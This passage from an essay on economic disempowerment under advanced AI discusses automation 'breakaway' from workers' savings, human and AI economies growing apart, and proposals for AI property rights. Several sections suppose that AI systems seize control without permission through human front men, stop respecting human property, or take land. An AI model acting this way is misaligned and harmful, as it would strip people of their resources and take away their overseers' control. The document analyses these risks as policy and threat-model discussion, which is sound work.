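Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, and ties between tribes are stronger, yet these peoples have little influence over the states they live in. The comparison fits a separate economy well, since it could have lively schools, music and newspapers of its own and still have no effect on what happened outside it.

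### When automation can pay for itself

Workers supply savings as well as labour. Money in pension funds and bank accounts helps pay for factories and data centres, so the AI economy might still need workers' savings even if it needed little of their labour. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when that need ends, a point they call automation breakaway.

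In their model, income comes from physical capital, human work and "artificial labour", which does a worker's job but which people can own and multiply like a machine. People save part of each kind of income. The economy has reached breakaway when

$$\sigma^K Y^K + \sigma^{\Lambda} Y^{\Lambda} \ge T$$

Here $Y^K$ is income from capital, $Y^{\Lambda}$ is income from artificial labour, and each $\sigma$ is the share of the corresponding income that people save. $T$ is the lowest cost of maintaining the existing machines and AI while continuing to automate tasks. Workers' savings don't appear in the condition.

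Suppose total income is 100, of which workers get 60, capital 30 and artificial labour 10. Workers save 10% of their income, and the owners of capital and AI save 40% of theirs. If automation needs savings of $T = 20$, the owners' 16 isn't enough, and the other 4 must come from the 6 that workers save. Later, workers' income falls to 30, artificial labour's rises to 40, and $T$ rises to 25. The owners now save 28, which is enough to fund automation without the workers' savings.

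Workers still earn 30% of all income at that point. Breakaway can come well before full automation, so people could lose their influence as savers while employers still needed them for some tasks. Breakaway can also happen without AI making the economy more productive. If automating another task slightly lowers output but shifts enough income from workers to the owners of AI, the owners' savings can still rise.

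Breakaway may not last, however. When the owners' savings only just cover the cost of further automation, each new step has to increase those savings by at least as much as it increases the cost. If the last few tasks were very expensive to automate, the AI economy might need workers' savings again.

Breakaway also doesn't determine what happens to wages. In the model, adding artificial labour lowers total wages only if it is a close enough substitute for human labour. If a third of income goes to capital, the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour must be above 3, which means that a 1% change in their relative price leads firms to change the ratio in which they use them by more than 3%. As full automation approaches, total wages can shrink towards zero while the few people who still have jobs earn as much as ever.

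*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar work for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people decline. Edhan and Hellman's model shows one way that assumption could fail. If automation cuts wages before owners can finance it alone, savings fall and progress may stall. After breakaway, the assumption is safer, at least financially.

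People shut out of the AI economy would have few savings to withhold from it, so forming a separate economy would change little for them directly. It would matter more to the better-off workers they might want as allies.

### Two economies growing at different speeds

The dual economy that Growiec and colleagues describe, in which people and AI systems own capital side by side, requires AI that can do every essential task without people, controls what it earns, and respects human property. Companies might hand over control to AI because rivals that had done so were making more money. AI systems might also take control without permission, using human front men if the law didn't let them own anything.

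The human share of capital then shrinks because the human economy grows more slowly than the AI economy, even if nobody takes anything from people. Suppose people and AI systems each start with half of all capital, and human capital grows by 3% a year while AI capital grows by 10%. After 50 years, people own more than four times as much as they started with, but only 3.6% of the total. If people also earned 10% but spent 30% of their returns, their capital would grow by 7% a year and they would end up with 20% of the total. To keep their half, they would have to invest as well as the AI systems and spend no larger a share of their returns.

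Members of a separate economy would have little to invest, so their share would be close to zero from the start. This would hurt them most when they needed something in fixed supply, such as land. If the two economies came into conflict over such resources, AI might stop respecting human property, though Growiec and colleagues allow that the AI economy could avoid the conflict by operating entirely in space.

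### Would owners and voters lose control?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that AI would come to own much. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that if people own the AI, they receive its earnings, and that competition gives them no reason to let it keep the money. If AI systems did earn wages, anyone could make more systems, which would drive their wages down towards the cost of running them. Governments could tax whatever was left. People could also have AI invest for them, and because the change would be gradual, they could see problems coming and respond.

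Davidson accepts that most people might lose power, but he thinks it would pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He finds it hard to see how those few could lose it too if they had AI that served them honestly. He guesses that this is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

For the members of a separate economy, the disagreement over whether a few hundred people or nobody would control the AI economy is mostly about who would have power over them. They own almost no capital, so they would be about as powerless either way. A few hundred people might be easier to shame into leaving them alone, but might also want their land.

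Kulveit replied in the comments that people can hold power in name without having it. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but the monarch no longer has much control over how much they collect or who spends it. Presidents and chief executives might lose power in the same way if AI systems came to serve the institution instead of the person in charge. Another commenter objected that English kings hadn't lost power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

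Duvenaud's example of the English aristocracy avoids that problem. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, pointed out that people don't generally regard the aristocracy's decline as bad. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people and could at least get jobs.

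Duvenaud also doubts that ordinary people could invest as well as insiders. For example, at the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, the public could not directly buy shares in Anthropic. He agrees with Davidson that honest AI advisers are the best reason for hope, but he expects governments to keep the most capable AI for themselves and to stop citizens from using their own AI to organise effective protests.

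Other writers put more trust in politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form called an A-corp for AI agents, argues that people would keep the power to vote and regulate AI. Governments could tax AI and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. The paper also suggests that such taxes might do less harm than taxes on people, because people may choose to work less when taxed, while AI may have no clear sense of leisure. This would protect people as long as elected governments still did what voters wanted, which *Gradual Disempowerment* questions.

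### Who would protect the villagers' land?

Economists' models usually assume secure property, including the models in which villagers can live on their own acre. In practice, a farmer owns a field because a land registry records it and the police will remove anyone who ignores that record. Kulveit reminded Davidson that people in Britain and America consider property rights very stable but rely on the state to enforce them.

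Davidson answered that people already depend on the state for this. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that wages make a loss easier to survive, since a worker who loses her savings can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good argument for keeping a separate economy as insurance, because a person who had lost everything could still work there in exchange for food. The insurance would fail if the village lost its land at the same time.

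Some writers hope that AI systems would help protect property if they owned some themselves. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that people's shares and benefits will be worth something only if today's laws and property rights survive, so AI systems should have an interest in keeping them. Guive Assadi makes a similar proposal in *The case for AI property rights*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host described the future under discussion as one in which AI does basically all the work and people live off the land and companies they own. If the AI systems took that property, each would have reason to fear that its own might be taken next.

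Assadi notes that this works only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by switching to different rules. They might prefer rules that protect only the property of AI systems, or only the property of beings with a superhuman ability to coordinate. A single superintelligent system might recognise no property except its own.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, rely on trade instead. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that if AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, they could make many small deals with people that benefit both sides. Each side would then gain more from peace than from violence, although Salib and Goldstein caution that these rights are "not a panacea".

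Their argument applies least to people who don't trade, because the AI economy would lose almost nothing by evicting a self-sufficient village, whereas it would lose a lot by fighting a good customer. Assadi's argument covers villagers better, because a general rule against taking property protects an acre of farmland as much as a data centre. But a legal system can protect large owners while failing small ones, as England's did when Parliament enclosed the commons.

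Duvenaud described a case very close to a separate economy, in which a family or small commune has opted out of the economy and lives happily on an acre of land. Others come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same land and sunlight could support millions of digital minds. A land tax could push the family out without anyone having to seize the acre. He pointed out that people already defend property taxes for getting older couples to leave houses that are too big for them.

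The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why AI would bother to take human land, when space has so many more resources that leaving people half of Earth's surface would be a tiny sacrifice. Duvenaud replied that someone would have to promise the land to people on everyone's behalf, and that without an authority able to do so, whoever lived next to it would still want it. Wiblin is probably right about a distant future in which AI has spread through space, but the danger to people in a separate economy would be greater in the decades before that, when Earth was still the cheapest place to build.

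### What people could refuse or demand

A separate economy, government payments and shared ownership of capital could all keep people fed, but they would differ in what they let people refuse or demand.

Someone on a basic income can turn down a bad job and buy things no village could make. But defying the government is risky for them, because it could stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would lose their economic influence over the state while the state gained influence over them. Duvenaud expects that many people would become full-time activists, because lobbying for larger payments would be the only way to get ahead. He thinks this would make politics unstable and give governments a reason to sideline their citizens. *Position* therefore urges governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to care about the public.

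Universal basic capital would give people an income that they couldn't sell or gamble away, but no say over the companies unless their shares came with votes. Davidson suggests that governments give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. A government that wanted to hurt people would then have to take away their investments, which is harder than not renewing a payment.

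People who owned enough capital could also threaten to withhold the savings that pay for further automation. In the breakaway example, owners save 28 units and further automation costs 25. If the public owned a tenth of the capital and AI and stopped saving, the other owners would still save 25.2, which is enough. If the public owned half, the other owners would save only 14, and they would have to save 71% of their income instead of 40% to pay for the automation themselves. The threat would work only if people could decide what to do with their returns, which they couldn't do if a fund automatically reinvested the money for them.

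| | What people could refuse | What they could demand | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate economy | Bad jobs, and conditions on benefits they can live without | Little, except through votes and courts | Loss of land, or taxes they can't pay |
| Government payments | Bad jobs | Larger payments, through votes | A decision to cut or stop them |
| Shared capital without votes | Bad jobs | Their share of the profits, through the courts | Confiscation |
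| Shared capital with votes | Bad jobs and some company plans | Changes in how AI companies behave | Confiscation, or managers who ignore shareholders |

These arrangements would work better together. A household that could live on its own harvest would risk less by voting against the government that paid its basic income, because a missed payment wouldn't leave it hungry. Dividends could pay the village's property tax and buy its medicines, and voting shares would give its members a say in the AI economy, which farming would not.

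People would do best to acquire both land and shares early, because AI could make land much more expensive and because workers have more bargaining power while employers still need them. In the earlier example, AI raised the price of an acre from 6 units to 150.
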